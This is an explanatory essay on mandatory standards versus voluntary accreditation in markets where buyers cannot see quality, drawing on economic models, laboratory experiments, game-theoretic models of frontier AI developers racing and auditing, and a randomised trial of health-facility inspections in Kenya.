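# Mandatory Regulation and Voluntary Accreditation When Competition Rewards Cutting Corners

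## The choice between mandatory standards and voluntary accreditation

A mandatory standard is a minimum level of quality or safety that the law requires of every firm in a market, with a penalty for falling short. Voluntary accreditation is recognition that a firm may choose to seek from an outside body. Governments and industries use both, often side by side, in fields such as hospitals and building materials. Both address the problem that buyers often cannot judge what they are buying. A firm can then save time or money by cutting corners, which means lowering quality or safety in a way that buyers or the public cannot readily see.

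### Why quality stays hidden

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can learn their quality. Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods in 1970, and Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods in 1973. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives everyday examples. Clothes are search goods because a shopper can inspect them before paying. Wine is an experience good because nobody knows how a bottle tastes until it is open. A car repair is a credence good, which the buyer has to take on trust, because a driver whose car runs again still cannot tell whether the new part was necessary. Sometimes the buyer never learns anything, as with tinned tuna, which looks the same whether or not the boat that caught it spares dolphins.

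Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe how an expert seller can exploit this ignorance by providing a cheap fix when the customer needs an expensive one (undertreatment), providing an expensive fix when a cheap one would do (overtreatment), or billing for work never done (overcharging). Cutting corners is closest to undertreatment, but most of the field evidence concerns the other two. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and 28% of their recommendations were for treatment.

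When customers can't see the difference in quality, sellers who cut corners can win work by charging less. Suppose it costs a tiler £900 to waterproof a shower properly, or £600 to do the job without the membrane behind the tiles. The finished walls look identical. The careful tiler cannot quote less than £900 for long, while the careless one can quote £750, make £150 and win every customer who compares prices. The careful tiler must then prove the work is better, start skipping the membrane too, or leave the trade. Economists have formally modelled how far such a market breaks down, starting with George Akerlof in 1970.

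In a laboratory experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, 936 participants traded as buyers and sellers in 16 versions of a market in which only the seller knew what the buyer needed. The versions differed in whether sellers had to supply sufficient quality (a stand-in for legal liability) and whether buyers could verify what they had received, recognise sellers from earlier rounds, or choose among several sellers. Competition lowered prices and produced the most trade. Without liability, however, sellers often supplied insufficient quality, and competition did not make the market as a whole more efficient. Reputation made little difference. An earlier experiment by Steffen Huck and colleagues, which Dulleck and colleagues discuss, found that both reputation and competition improved outcomes for experience goods, whose quality buyers can judge once they have used them. Competition therefore seems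 to cause problems when buyers cannot judge quality even after purchase.

The strength of competition's effect on hidden quality is less clear outside the laboratory. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, found significantly more fraud in their laboratory market when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed. Yet Gottschalk and colleagues found that the density of dentists in an area had no significant influence on overtreatment. The two results do not directly conflict, because density is a crude measure of competition and overtreatment is a different fault from skimping. But more competition may not always worsen hidden quality.

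Liability did the most good in the 936-person experiment, but ordinary lawsuits are not enough, partly because a customer can enforce a duty to supply adequate work only by proving that the result was inadequate. For the tuna, or for a shower that leaks nine years later, that proof may be impossible or come too late.

### Harm to the buyer and harm to others

If a badly tiled shower leaks into the flat below, it also harms the neighbour, who had no say in choosing the tiler. Harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller is called external harm. A trustworthy label on good tilers would let the flat's owner pick one, and an owner who picked a bad one to save money would at least have made that choice. But the label protects the neighbour only if the owner cares about neighbours or expects to pay for their ceiling.

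American regulators make the same distinction. The US Environmental Protection Agency (2010), in its guidelines for economic analysis, lists three categories of market failure from the White House budget office's Circular A-4: externalities, market power, and inadequate or asymmetric information. The circular's 2003 edition is current again because the White House (2025) ordered a return to it in place of a 2023 revision. The EPA guidelines advise officials to identify the failure first, because its type often suggests the remedy. By that reasoning, information is a natural remedy for buyers' ignorance but a weak one for external harm. Many markets have both problems, and in some the person most at risk is hardly a party to the sale. In England and Wales, for example, police forces buy forensic laboratory tests, and a defendant may go to prison on a wrong result.

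### From reputation to licensing

The possible regimes range from no compulsion to a great deal of it. They are listed below roughly in order of how tightly each one controls the quality of the product itself.

Where regulation is lightest, reputation alone maintains quality. A café that serves bad coffee loses its regulars, so no one needs to write a rule about it.

Mandatory disclosure requires a firm to publish a fact about its quality but lets the firm decide what to do about it. For example, the Food Standards Agency and local authorities run a scheme in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that rates the hygiene of restaurants and takeaways from 0 (urgent improvement necessary) to 5 (very good). Businesses have had to display their rating at their premises in Wales since 2013 and in Northern Ireland since 2016, but display is voluntary in England. *Upward trend of hygiene rating display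 continues in England* (Food Safety News, 2025) reported that almost three-quarters of English businesses displayed a rating, the highest share since monitoring began in 2011, and that more businesses claimed to display one than actually did. Businesses with low ratings have the most reason not to display them, though customers can still look them up online. Local officials in Wales told the agency's researchers that compulsory display had helped to raise hygiene standards, but this is weak evidence because it is the opinion of people who enforce the rule. The agency now wants compulsory display in England too, according to *FSA targets overhaul of registration system and mandatory hygiene rating display* (Asian Trader).

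In voluntary certification, an outside body states that a firm, product or person meets a standard, but firms without certification may still sell. For example, an engineering workshop might pay an auditor to confirm that it meets ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management.

The word "accreditation" has two senses. In the system built around ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, it means recognition of the laboratories and certifiers themselves. *Accreditation vs Certification*, a guide from Britain's government-appointed accreditation body, UKAS, calls certifiers "the checkers" and says UKAS checks them. The workshop with the ISO 9001 certificate is therefore certified, and only its auditor can be accredited. This kind of accreditation covers only specific work, so a laboratory accredited to test saliva swabs for COVID-19 antigens is not automatically accredited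 to test other samples or to test for other antigens. In hospitals and colleges, accreditation means approval of the provider itself. The law professor Havighurst (1994), in *The Place of Private Accrediting Among the Instruments of Government*, defines it as a private body's formal opinion on whether an institution's services are acceptable under objective quality standards. A hospital's accreditation is closer to what ISO calls certification.

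A voluntary scheme puts pressure on organisations when large purchasers insist on it. The Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) gives the example of American managed care organisations, which sell health coverage. State or federal agencies already regulated them, but many employers also looked for accreditation by a private body, the National Committee for Quality Assurance, as a sign of performance above the legal minimum. The law did not require accreditation, but organisations that wanted those employers' business had good reason to apply for it.

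Deemed status goes further by making private accreditation count legally as meeting a public requirement. American hospitals must satisfy federal conditions before Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, will pay them. A state agency can inspect the hospital, or, according to the Louisiana Department of Health, the hospital can rely on accreditation from a private organisation that the federal government has approved. The largest of these accreditors, the Joint Commission, used to hold its position by statute. Congress removed that privilege from July 2010, according to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The Commission now needs CMS approval, as its rivals do. Under the current federal rule, hospitals with deemed status remain subject to validation surveys, in which the government re-inspects some of them.

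A mandatory standard does not let sellers opt out. A building code, for instance, binds everyone who builds a house in the area. Licensing, which forbids anyone from selling a service without official permission, is stricter because it stops unapproved sellers before their first sale. Medicine is the usual example of licensing.

Mandatory rules can also rely on private bodies. Havighurst points out that building codes frequently adopt private organisations' product certificates, and that American states license only doctors from medical schools accredited by a joint venture of medical interests. As he explains, a private accreditor publishes an opinion, and others decide whether to rely on it. When a government makes that opinion a condition of doing business, the government, not the accreditor, shuts out firms that lack approval.

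### Who must comply, who checks, and who pays

Arguments about "regulation" and "self-regulation" tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether firms may opt out, whether the checker is a public official or a private company, and who pays the checker. Existing schemes combine the answers in many ways.

| Scheme | Who must comply | Who checks | Who pays the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene rating display in Wales | Every food business the scheme covers | Local authority | Mostly taxpayers |
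| ISO 9001 certificate | Firms that choose to | Private certification body | The firm |
| US hospital with deemed status | Every hospital that wants Medicare payments | Private accreditor, with government validation surveys | The hospital, through fees |
| Annual roadworthiness (MOT) test in Britain | Owners of most cars over three years old | Usually a private garage | The car's owner |

The MOT test is compulsory, like the Welsh hygiene sticker. But as with the ISO certificate, the party under inspection chooses and pays the inspector, an arrangement known as client-paid inspection. If paying customers get lenient inspectors, both schemes have this problem, and making the ISO certificate compulsory would not solve it. ISO notes that in some industries a law or contract requires certification.

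The organization that checks compliance with a standard may not be the one that wrote it. The Institute of Medicine describes a private accreditor of animal laboratories that writes no standards of its own and checks compliance with government rules and a published guide. At the time of the Institute's report, the Joint Commission applied hospital standards quite different from Medicare's.

### The main arguments

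Supporters of mandatory standards argue that a voluntary scheme cannot bind firms that decline to join, and that firms with the most to hide have the most reason to decline. A common minimum, they add, removes the price advantage of skimping because every competitor bears the same cost, and it can protect people outside the transaction whom buyers do not consider. They also distrust private accreditors, which do not answer to the public. The Institute of Medicine records a constant worry that the "fox is guarding the henhouse", and Havighurst, who is broadly sympathetic to private accreditation, concedes that industries often set it up partly to head off government regulation.

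Supporters of voluntary accreditation reply that private bodies can revise their standards faster than an agency that must follow rulemaking procedure. User fees, rather than taxes, cover the cost. A voluntary standard can be much stricter than the minimum a legislature could impose on everyone. Buyers can still choose something cheaper or different, whereas licensing can protect established firms from new rivals and raise prices.

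Supporters of voluntary accreditation also disagree about how many accreditors a field should have. A common fear is that competing accreditors will win clients by being lenient. Havighurst thinks this danger is greatest when the government makes all accreditors enforce the same standard, because they then compete mainly on leniency and price. Accreditors with different ideas of quality could compete by being stricter, and would give consumers more information than a single official arbiter does.

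### Frontier AI and the kinds of evidence

The same dispute has now reached artificial intelligence. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several have published safety frameworks, which are policies stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network. An audit is a broader check of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. Frontier AI combines hidden quality with external harm. A customer can judge within minutes whether a model writes good code but can hardly judge how carefully its developer looked for dangerous capabilities, and if the model helps a criminal, the victim may never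 have used it.

Different kinds of evidence about the remedies can establish different things. A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Laboratory experiments let researchers change one condition at a time, which field data seldom allow, as Dulleck and colleagues observe, but people trading for modest sums in an afternoon may not behave like firms. In a randomised trial, firms or inspectors are randomly assigned to work under a new rule, so a clear difference afterwards is due to the rule, at least in that place and at that scale.

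Legislators do not assign national laws at random, so researchers compare outcomes before and after a new law, or between places with and without it. Both comparisons depend on the assumption that nothing else changed the outcome at the same time. Comparing members and non-members of a voluntary scheme is easier but less reliable, because the two groups may have differed before the members joined, which is known as the selection effect. For example, the hospitals that apply for accreditation may be the ones that were already well run. Inspectors' records can reveal leniency, for instance when suspiciously many results fall just inside the legal limit, but the records alone are not enough to measure the harm that followed. Researchers can use case histories to trace how a failure happened step by step, but not to estimate how common such failures are. There are few frontier AI developers and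 the first laws that bind them are recent, so much of the evidence on AI consists of case histories and comparisons between what a developer promised and what it did.

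## What economic models predict when buyers cannot see quality

### How hidden quality drives out good sellers

A careful tiler who cannot prove that their work is better may leave the trade. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show that such departures can shut down a whole market. In a version of its example with larger numbers, cars are worth between nothing and £2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car ought to be sold, but only the owner knows its value. At a price of £2,000, every owner will sell. The average car on offer is then worth £1,000 to its owner and £1,500 to a buyer, so nobody will pay £2,000. At £1,500, the owners of the best cars withdraw, the average value to owners falls to £750, and buyers will pay no more than £1,125. Each price cut removes the best cars still on offer,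 and the same problem recurs at every lower price, so no cars are sold.

The collapse is total only because of the values the model assumes. If each car were worth more than twice as much to buyers as to its owner, every car would sell. Many used cars do sell in practice, and Akerlof listed some reasons, including guarantees, brand names and, for services, the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awarded Akerlof a share of that year's economics prize, called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

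Owners of good cars also want to prove that their cars are good. Lecture notes from MIT pair Akerlof's result with its rough inverse, the full disclosure principle. If proof is free and believable, the owner of the best car will supply it. Buyers then think less of the cars without proof, which gives the owner of the next best car a reason to supply it too, and so on until only the worst car has none. By this logic, nobody needs to force sellers to disclose quality, because buyers will infer that a seller who offers no proof has a bad car. The logic fails if proof is expensive or if buyers do not notice that it is missing. The English food businesses that display no hygiene rating evidently still find customers.

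In Akerlof's model, owners cannot change the quality of the car they have, but a firm can choose whether to cut corners on each sale. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981) asked what would stop a firm from doing so when no court can enforce a promise of quality. Their answer was a price above the cost of production, because a firm that cheats stands to lose the extra profit on future sales.

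Suppose a safe unit costs 12 to make and an unsafe one costs 6. A firm that passes off unsafe units as safe saves 6 on each until its customers find out and leave. If they find out after a year, and the firm discounts future income at 10% a year, selling safe units is at least as profitable as cheating once the price reaches 12.60. A longer delay requires a bigger premium over the cost of a safe unit, because the cheating firm saves 6 a unit for longer and loses its future profits later. The premium must be at least 6 × (1.1ⁿ − 1), where n is the number of years before customers find out. For a fault that takes nine years to appear, like the leaking shower, the premium is 8.15 and the price 20.15, which may be more than the product is worth to any buyer.

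New firms will want a share of that profit. Klein and Leffler argued that firms compete for it by spending it in advance on things that lose their value if the business fails, such as a custom-fitted shop or a costly advertising campaign. This spending also shows customers how much the firm has to lose. The mechanism is weak for a firm close to bankruptcy, which already has little to lose. It does not protect third parties when a fault harms only them, because satisfied customers have no reason to leave.

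### What a minimum standard changes

Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) analysed what happens if the law bars the worst sellers from a market like Akerlof's. The used-car example shows why this can help. If the law bans the sale of any car worth less than £500 to its owner, the cars on offer at a price of £1,500 are worth between £500 and £1,500 to their owners, with an average of £1,000. They are therefore worth £1,500 on average to buyers, so trade can begin. If the minimum is about £667, every car above it sells. The ban does no harm here because the worst cars were not selling anyway.

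In a market that already works to some extent, a minimum standard has the drawback of removing cheap options and raising prices. Leland found that a standard is most likely to raise welfare when buyers care a lot about quality, demand does not fall much as prices rise, better quality costs little to provide, and poor quality is worth little to anyone.

The level of the standard depends on who sets it. When a stricter standard makes sellers scarcer, the price rises and money moves from customers to sellers. A government concerned with everyone's welfare would disregard this transfer, because the sellers' gain equals the customers' loss. A profession that writes its own entry rule counts the higher fees as a gain, so it has a reason to raise the standard past the point where better quality is worth its cost. Leland noted that a profession could also set the standard too low, but thought that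 too high was more likely. This argument assumes that the profession can stop people who fail the standard from selling. A trade association with a voluntary scheme cannot make sellers scarcer, since those it turns away can go on selling, and it may well be tempted to choose a standard that its members already meet.

Licences usually require training and seldom regulate the quality of the work itself. Carl Shapiro's *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (1986) models them as training requirements. In the model, trained people can do good work more cheaply than untrained people, so they gain less by skimping. Licensing benefits customers who care about quality, but customers who would have been happy with something cheaper pay for training they do not want. A certificate that shows who has trained lets these customers keep buying from untrained sellers. But certification can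 also be wasteful, because sellers may train more than the work requires in order to stand out.

A minimum standard can also affect firms that already exceed it. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models two firms that each pay for quality up front, in design or equipment, and then set prices. Without a standard, the firms choose very different levels of quality, because similar products would force them into a price war. A minimum standard makes the low-quality firm improve. The high-quality firm then improves too, but only enough to restore part of the gap, because each further improvement costs more than the last. Both firms end up with better products and compete harder, so every consumer gains as long as the standard is not too strict.

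A randomised trial of inspections at health facilities in Kenya has since tested this prediction. Buyers in Ronnen's model can see quality, however, so its result applies to hidden quality only once something, such as a posted inspection result, has revealed it. The model's result also requires firms to compete on price. Tommaso Valletti (2000) found that a mild standard lowers total welfare if firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

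### A certificate and a mandate compared

This comparison of the two remedies uses the same costs as before, 12 for a safe unit and 6 for an unsafe one. Careful buyers value a safe unit at 20 and an unsafe one at 8, while thrifty buyers value them at 13 and 8. Certifying a unit costs 1, and so does enforcing a mandate. Competition keeps every price equal to cost. This rules out Klein and Leffler's premium, so nobody supplies safe units without outside checks.

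With no scheme, every buyer pays 6 for an unsafe unit worth 8 and gains 2. A certificate brings safe units to market at 13. Careful buyers choose these and gain 7, which is 5 more than before. Thrifty buyers value a safe unit at only 13, so they keep buying the uncertified unit and still gain 2. Under a mandate, only the safe unit is sold, at 13. Careful buyers again gain 7, but thrifty buyers gain nothing and so lose the 2 per unit they had before.

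| Net benefit per unit | No scheme | Certificate | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful buyer | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Thrifty buyer | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Thrifty buyer, less external harm of 5 per unsafe unit | −3 | −3 | 0 |

Now suppose that each unsafe unit also does external harm of 5. Under the certificate, a thrifty buyer's purchase benefits the buyer by 2 and harms a stranger by 5, a net loss of 3. The mandate prevents this loss, so it is now better than the certificate by 3 on each such purchase, whereas without the external harm it was worse by 2. Careful buyers do not affect the comparison because they buy safe units either way. The mandate is better when the external harm exceeds 2 per unsafe unit. Even then, thrifty buyers lose 2 from the mandate, so they have reason to oppose it.

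A charge on uncertified units, equal to the harm they do, would work in both cases. With a charge of 5, the uncertified unit costs 11, thrifty buyers no longer want it, and the outcome is the same as under the mandate. If the harm were only 1, the unit would cost 7 and thrifty buyers would go on buying it, as they should. But the government must know how large the harm is to set the charge.

These results assume that the checker certifies only safe units. If one certified unit in four is unsafe, a certified unit is worth 17 on average to careful buyers, and their gain from the certificate falls from 5 to 2. A mandate that relies on the same checker will also let unsafe units through.

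### Safety races

In a technology race, cutting corners saves time as well as money, and whoever finishes first may take most of the profit. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two AI developers. A safe developer follows every precaution, at a small cost, and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and moves at a higher speed, s. The first to finish wins a large prize, and developers who finish together share it. But with probability p, a disaster wipes out everything the unsafe developer has won. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

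Suppose the prize is so large that other costs and earnings hardly matter, and let s be 1.5. Winnings here are those expected over the time a safe race takes, as a fraction of the prize. Two safe developers expect 0.5 each. Two unsafe ones also split the prize, but they win prizes 1.5 times as fast and keep them only if they escape disaster, so each expects 0.75 × (1 − p). An unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize and expects 1.5 × (1 − p), while the safe rival gets almost nothing.

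| Disaster probability | Each developer, both safe | Each developer, both unsafe | Unsafe developer with a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if the probability of disaster, p, is greater than 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 when s is 1.5. Safety spreads only if a developer earns more by being safe when its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which requires p to be greater than 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. When p is below 0.33, unsafe development is better for the pair and spreads. When p is above 0.78, safe development is better and spreads without help. Between these thresholds is a dilemma region, where the pair would be better off safe but unsafe development spreads anyway.

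Sanctioning all unsafe development helps in the dilemma region but does harm where the risk is low. Han and colleagues simulated two institutional sanctions, the heavier of which cuts an unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. At a disaster probability of 0.2, a developer's expected payoff falls from 0.60 to 0.50 if the sanction leads both it and its rival to switch to safe development. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator who knew the disaster probability could hold back in such cases, but nobody knows it early in a technology's life.

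The alternative is a voluntary pledge. Before a race, two developers may promise each other to be safe. Sanctions apply only to a developer that breaks its promise, so one that refuses to pledge may take risks without penalty. Where the risk is low, refusers do well and useful risk-taking continues. In the dilemma region, pledging spreads because pledgers are safe only with other pledgers and race unsafely against a refuser. At a disaster probability of 0.6, a refuser therefore gets 0.30 from a race in which both developers are unsafe, instead of the 0.60 it could have made against a safe rival, while two pledgers get 0.50 each. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares unconditional sanctions with sanctions for broken pledges. Both reduce unsafe behaviour in the dilemma region, but only unconditional sanctions cause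 over-regulation elsewhere.

### Testing the case for pledges

In the model, each developer can see whether its partner kept the pledge in the previous round. In practice, a breach may be as hard to see as the missing membrane behind the tiles. Suppose a cheat who is caught gets nothing. At a disaster probability of 0.6, undetected cheating against a safe partner yields 0.60, compared with 0.50 for honesty, so the chance of detection must exceed about 17% to deter it. At 0.4, undetected cheating yields 0.90, and the chance of detection must exceed about 44%. The pledge therefore needs the best monitoring near the low-risk end of the dilemma region, where cheating is most tempting.

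In Han and colleagues' model, either the wronged partner or an outside institution can punish a developer that breaks its pledge. When punishing slows the partner as much as it slows the offender, some developers sign the pledge and cheat, while others keep it but leave the punishing to somebody else. An institution avoids both problems, and Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to enforce the pledge. Signing would then be voluntary, but the pledge would be binding once signed, as with the Bangladesh Accord, a factory safety agreement between clothing brands and trade unions.

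Developers who never pledge are not sanctioned, but their rivals act as recklessly as they do. That threat may persuade a developer that cares about its own expected winnings to pledge, but if it fails, the race is unsafe. With several developers, a single refusal might lead all the others to act unsafely. Han and colleagues report similar safety outcomes in a variant where pledgers stay safe whatever their rivals do. It is unclear what would deter a refuser in that variant, since exploiting a safe rival yields a payoff of 0.60 when the probability of disaster is 0.6.

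The model's most serious weakness is that it measures social welfare as the sum of the developers' own winnings. If outsiders also lose as much as the prize is worth in a disaster, the disaster probability above which society prefers safety falls from 0.33 to 0.17. If they lose nine times the prize, it falls to 0.03. The developers' incentives do not change, so at a disaster probability of 0.2 refusers still prosper, although society would now want them to stop. Regulation that looked excessive becomes the correct policy, and the pledge scheme does not stop these refusers. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, concede that voluntary agreements ignore harm to outsiders and so, where such harm exists, cannot replace government targets that apply to every company.

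Real players may also vary more than the developers in these models, who mostly converge on one strategy by imitation. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with language models in an idealised race with the same speed advantage of 1.5, and reports that the people varied more while the language models took more extreme approaches. A pledge scheme that suits a population of imitators may work less well for a more varied one.

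### How to pay an auditor

Bova and colleagues study "regulatory markets", which Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. The government would set safety targets and require every AI company to hire a government-licensed private auditor. Competition among auditors should encourage them to find better and cheaper tests. But a company may prefer a lenient auditor, so Bova and colleagues ask what payment from the government would make auditors work hard.

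In their model, an auditor can be diligent or lazy. A diligent auditor detects an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lazy one detects nothing but gets a payoff 1 unit higher. Companies can see which kind of auditor they have before they decide how to behave. Under a range of conditions, they act safely if the auditor is diligent and cut corners if it is lazy.

A flat fee makes no difference, because the government cannot tell diligent auditors from lazy ones and so pays both. Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch also fails. Companies behave well when they see a diligent auditor, so that auditor catches nobody, earns no bounty and is still out of pocket by 1. In the simulations, auditors gave up on quality, and companies took as many risks as if no auditors existed.

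Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays every auditor but takes the money back from any auditor that missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. Suppose the payment is 1.2 and diligence costs an auditor an extra 1. A diligent auditor deters its companies from cutting corners, so it keeps the payment and gains 0.2 after costs. A lazy auditor's companies cut corners, so it loses the payment and ends with nothing. In general, the payment has to exceed the extra cost of diligence.

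This depends heavily on the government finding out what auditors miss, which it always does in the model. If it found only some of the misses, a lazy auditor would keep its 1.2 in the other cases, and diligence would earn more only if the government found more than five misses in six. With a payment of 2, the government would need to find more than half. Either way, it needs enough expertise of its own to check the auditors, and Bova and colleagues say that regulatory markets complement public oversight rather than replace it.

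Bova and colleagues also compare this market with a government that inspects companies directly and detects unsafe behaviour at the same 60% rate. Direct inspection reduces risk more and eliminates unsafe behaviour throughout the dilemma region. But it also punishes risk-taking where the risk is low, and this over-regulation makes it worse on balance when nobody knows how dangerous the technology is. Private auditors do better there because they stop trying when they cannot deter companies. Like the case for pledges, this advantage shrinks as external harm grows, and over-regulation stops being an important concern once that harm is large enough. Bova and colleagues also argue, without modelling it, that a company would find it harder to capture many private auditors than one public agency.

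### Can rivals slow down by agreement?

In Han and colleagues' race model, a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead assumes that a catastrophe at any AI laboratory destroys every laboratory's future profits. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A smaller share slows progress, which leaves more time for safety knowledge to accumulate before each new level of capability.

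A laboratory will accept a month's delay only if the delay removes enough danger. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over time, and derives the minimum amount that a month's delay must remove. If the laboratories chose a single pace together, this minimum would be the monthly discount rate, r, which Gan sets at 0.25%. When they race, it is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of laboratories, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three laboratories, the minimum is 8.3%. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, another 0.5 points arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 points come from the contest for the market.

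In Gan's main scenario, racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research. They take 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint profits would extend this period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If the rule could add no more than 12 months, the chance would be 47%.

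A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less. If one slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule achieves when it binds everyone. A joint pledge would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. Gan applies this reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed. Even if its audits led every laboratory to raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories would also speed up, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%.

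Gan stresses that these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 75% comes from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. If the starting chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the common rule still cuts it to about 4%, but below a starting chance of about 12%, Gan's method can no longer reproduce the race it is meant to explain. The median answer in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites is 5 to 10%, though the survey question does not assume a full-speed race. Gan also leaves out what customers gain from faster progress, so the slowest pace in the model is best for the laboratories but not necessarily for everyone else.

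*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about voluntary restraint. In Gan's model, laboratories pick a research share and stick to it, so a laboratory that breaks a pledge suffers no reprisal. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and both firms risk disaster whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge. Each firm can race or keep pace with safety knowledge.

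The outcome depends on how dangerous it is for firms to advance faster than safety knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh express this danger as an equivalent constant rate of disaster. Suppose safety knowledge advances at half of top racing speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate 1. If the danger is below 0.5, restraint cannot last, because either firm would do better to break away. If it is above 1, all-out racing is not stable, because a firm whose rival always races gains by slowing down for a while. Between 0.5 and 1, both restraint and all-out racing are stable. Two firms that keep pace with safety have reason to continue, since breaking away would start a race, but two firms that are already racing have no reason to stop.

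At a danger of 0.9, for example, a firm that has just caught up with safety and is slightly ahead of a racing rival earns 0.345 per unit of its initial profit if it keeps racing, and 0.340 if it slows until the rival catches up and then races. Neither firm will slow down first, even though both would prefer that they both slow down. An outside rule might be needed only to slow both firms at once, and self-interest could then keep them slow.

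A firm can retaliate only after it notices that its rival has broken away, and AI companies can develop models internally long before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay before each firm can see the other's progress. If the danger is a constant 0.9 whenever the firms outrun safety, mutual restraint is worth 0.40 to each firm per unit of its initial profit. Breaking away is worth 0.34 if the rival notices at once, but 0.42 if the rival never notices. At this level of danger, a voluntary agreement to slow down can therefore last only if each firm learns soon enough what the other is building.

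## Randomised trials of inspection, certification and auditor pay

Researchers in Kenya, Tanzania, Nigeria and India have tested inspection, certification and new ways of paying auditors by introducing them for some organisations, chosen at random, and not for others.

These trials cannot measure the effect of anything that all the groups in a trial shared, which often included the law itself.

| Trial | What the researchers varied | What every group had |
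|---|---|---|
| Kenya, health facilities | Regular inspections with warnings and closures; in some areas, a posted grade | A legal standard and a copy of the checklist |
| Tanzania, private health facilities | Improvement plans, mentoring and training | An assessment against the same standards, plus government star ratings |
| Nigeria, public health centres | Advice with mentoring, or advice alone | Public ownership |
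| Gujarat (India), factories | Who chose and paid the pollution auditor, and who checked the auditor's work | A legal pollution limit and a compulsory yearly audit |

### Inspections in Kenya

Kenya used to inspect about 4% of its health facilities a year, and in a 2012 national survey only 2% met minimum standards of patient safety. *Randomized Regulation* (Bedoya, Das and Dolinger, 2022) tested a stricter system that a World Bank team had developed with the health ministry and its regulatory boards. Government inspectors scored each facility on a 471-item checklist, from ventilation to waste management. Facilities that had no valid licence or scored below 10% faced immediate closure. Those scoring 10% to 40% were due another inspection after three months, and those scoring 41% to 60% after six months. Facilities in these two bands risked closure if they had not moved up a band by the third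 inspection. Only a score above 60% removed the threat, and 97% of facilities started at or below that level.

The trial covered all 1,348 facilities in three counties. Closing one clinic sends its patients to others nearby, so the researchers divided the facilities into 273 local markets and randomised whole markets. Nothing changed in 87 markets, 90 had inspections, and in the other 96 the inspectors also posted a letter grade from A to D on the wall. Inspections ran from November 2016 to December 2017. The research team then scored the facilities itself between March and August 2018.

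Facilities in inspected markets scored 5.2 points higher out of 100 than those in the other markets, which averaged 35.5. This difference of 0.49 standard deviations is roughly enough to move a median facility ahead of another fifth of facilities. Private facilities gained 6.3 points, while public ones gained 2.8 despite receiving no extra money. Small facilities improved more than large ones, so the gain for the average patient was 3.9 points. Facilities outside the inspected markets also received the checklist, but their scores did not change, which suggests that distributing a standard without inspections achieves little.

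The government closed 24% of the private facilities in inspected markets at some point, including 45% of those without a licence. Enforcing a closure took 70 days on average, although the rules called for one day, and many facilities later reopened, mostly still unlicensed. Private clinics that were unlicensed at the start were 8.9 percentage points more likely to have gone by the end of the trial than similar clinics elsewhere, of which 24% had gone. They also lost 43% of their daily patients, counting closed clinics as having none. But new unlicensed clinics replaced some that closed, and unlicensed clinics as a group treated about as many people as before.

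Bedoya and colleagues attribute 87% of the gain for the average patient in Kenya to improvements within facilities that stayed open, and only 5% to the departure of poor ones. In Leland's model, by contrast, a minimum standard works by removing the worst sellers.

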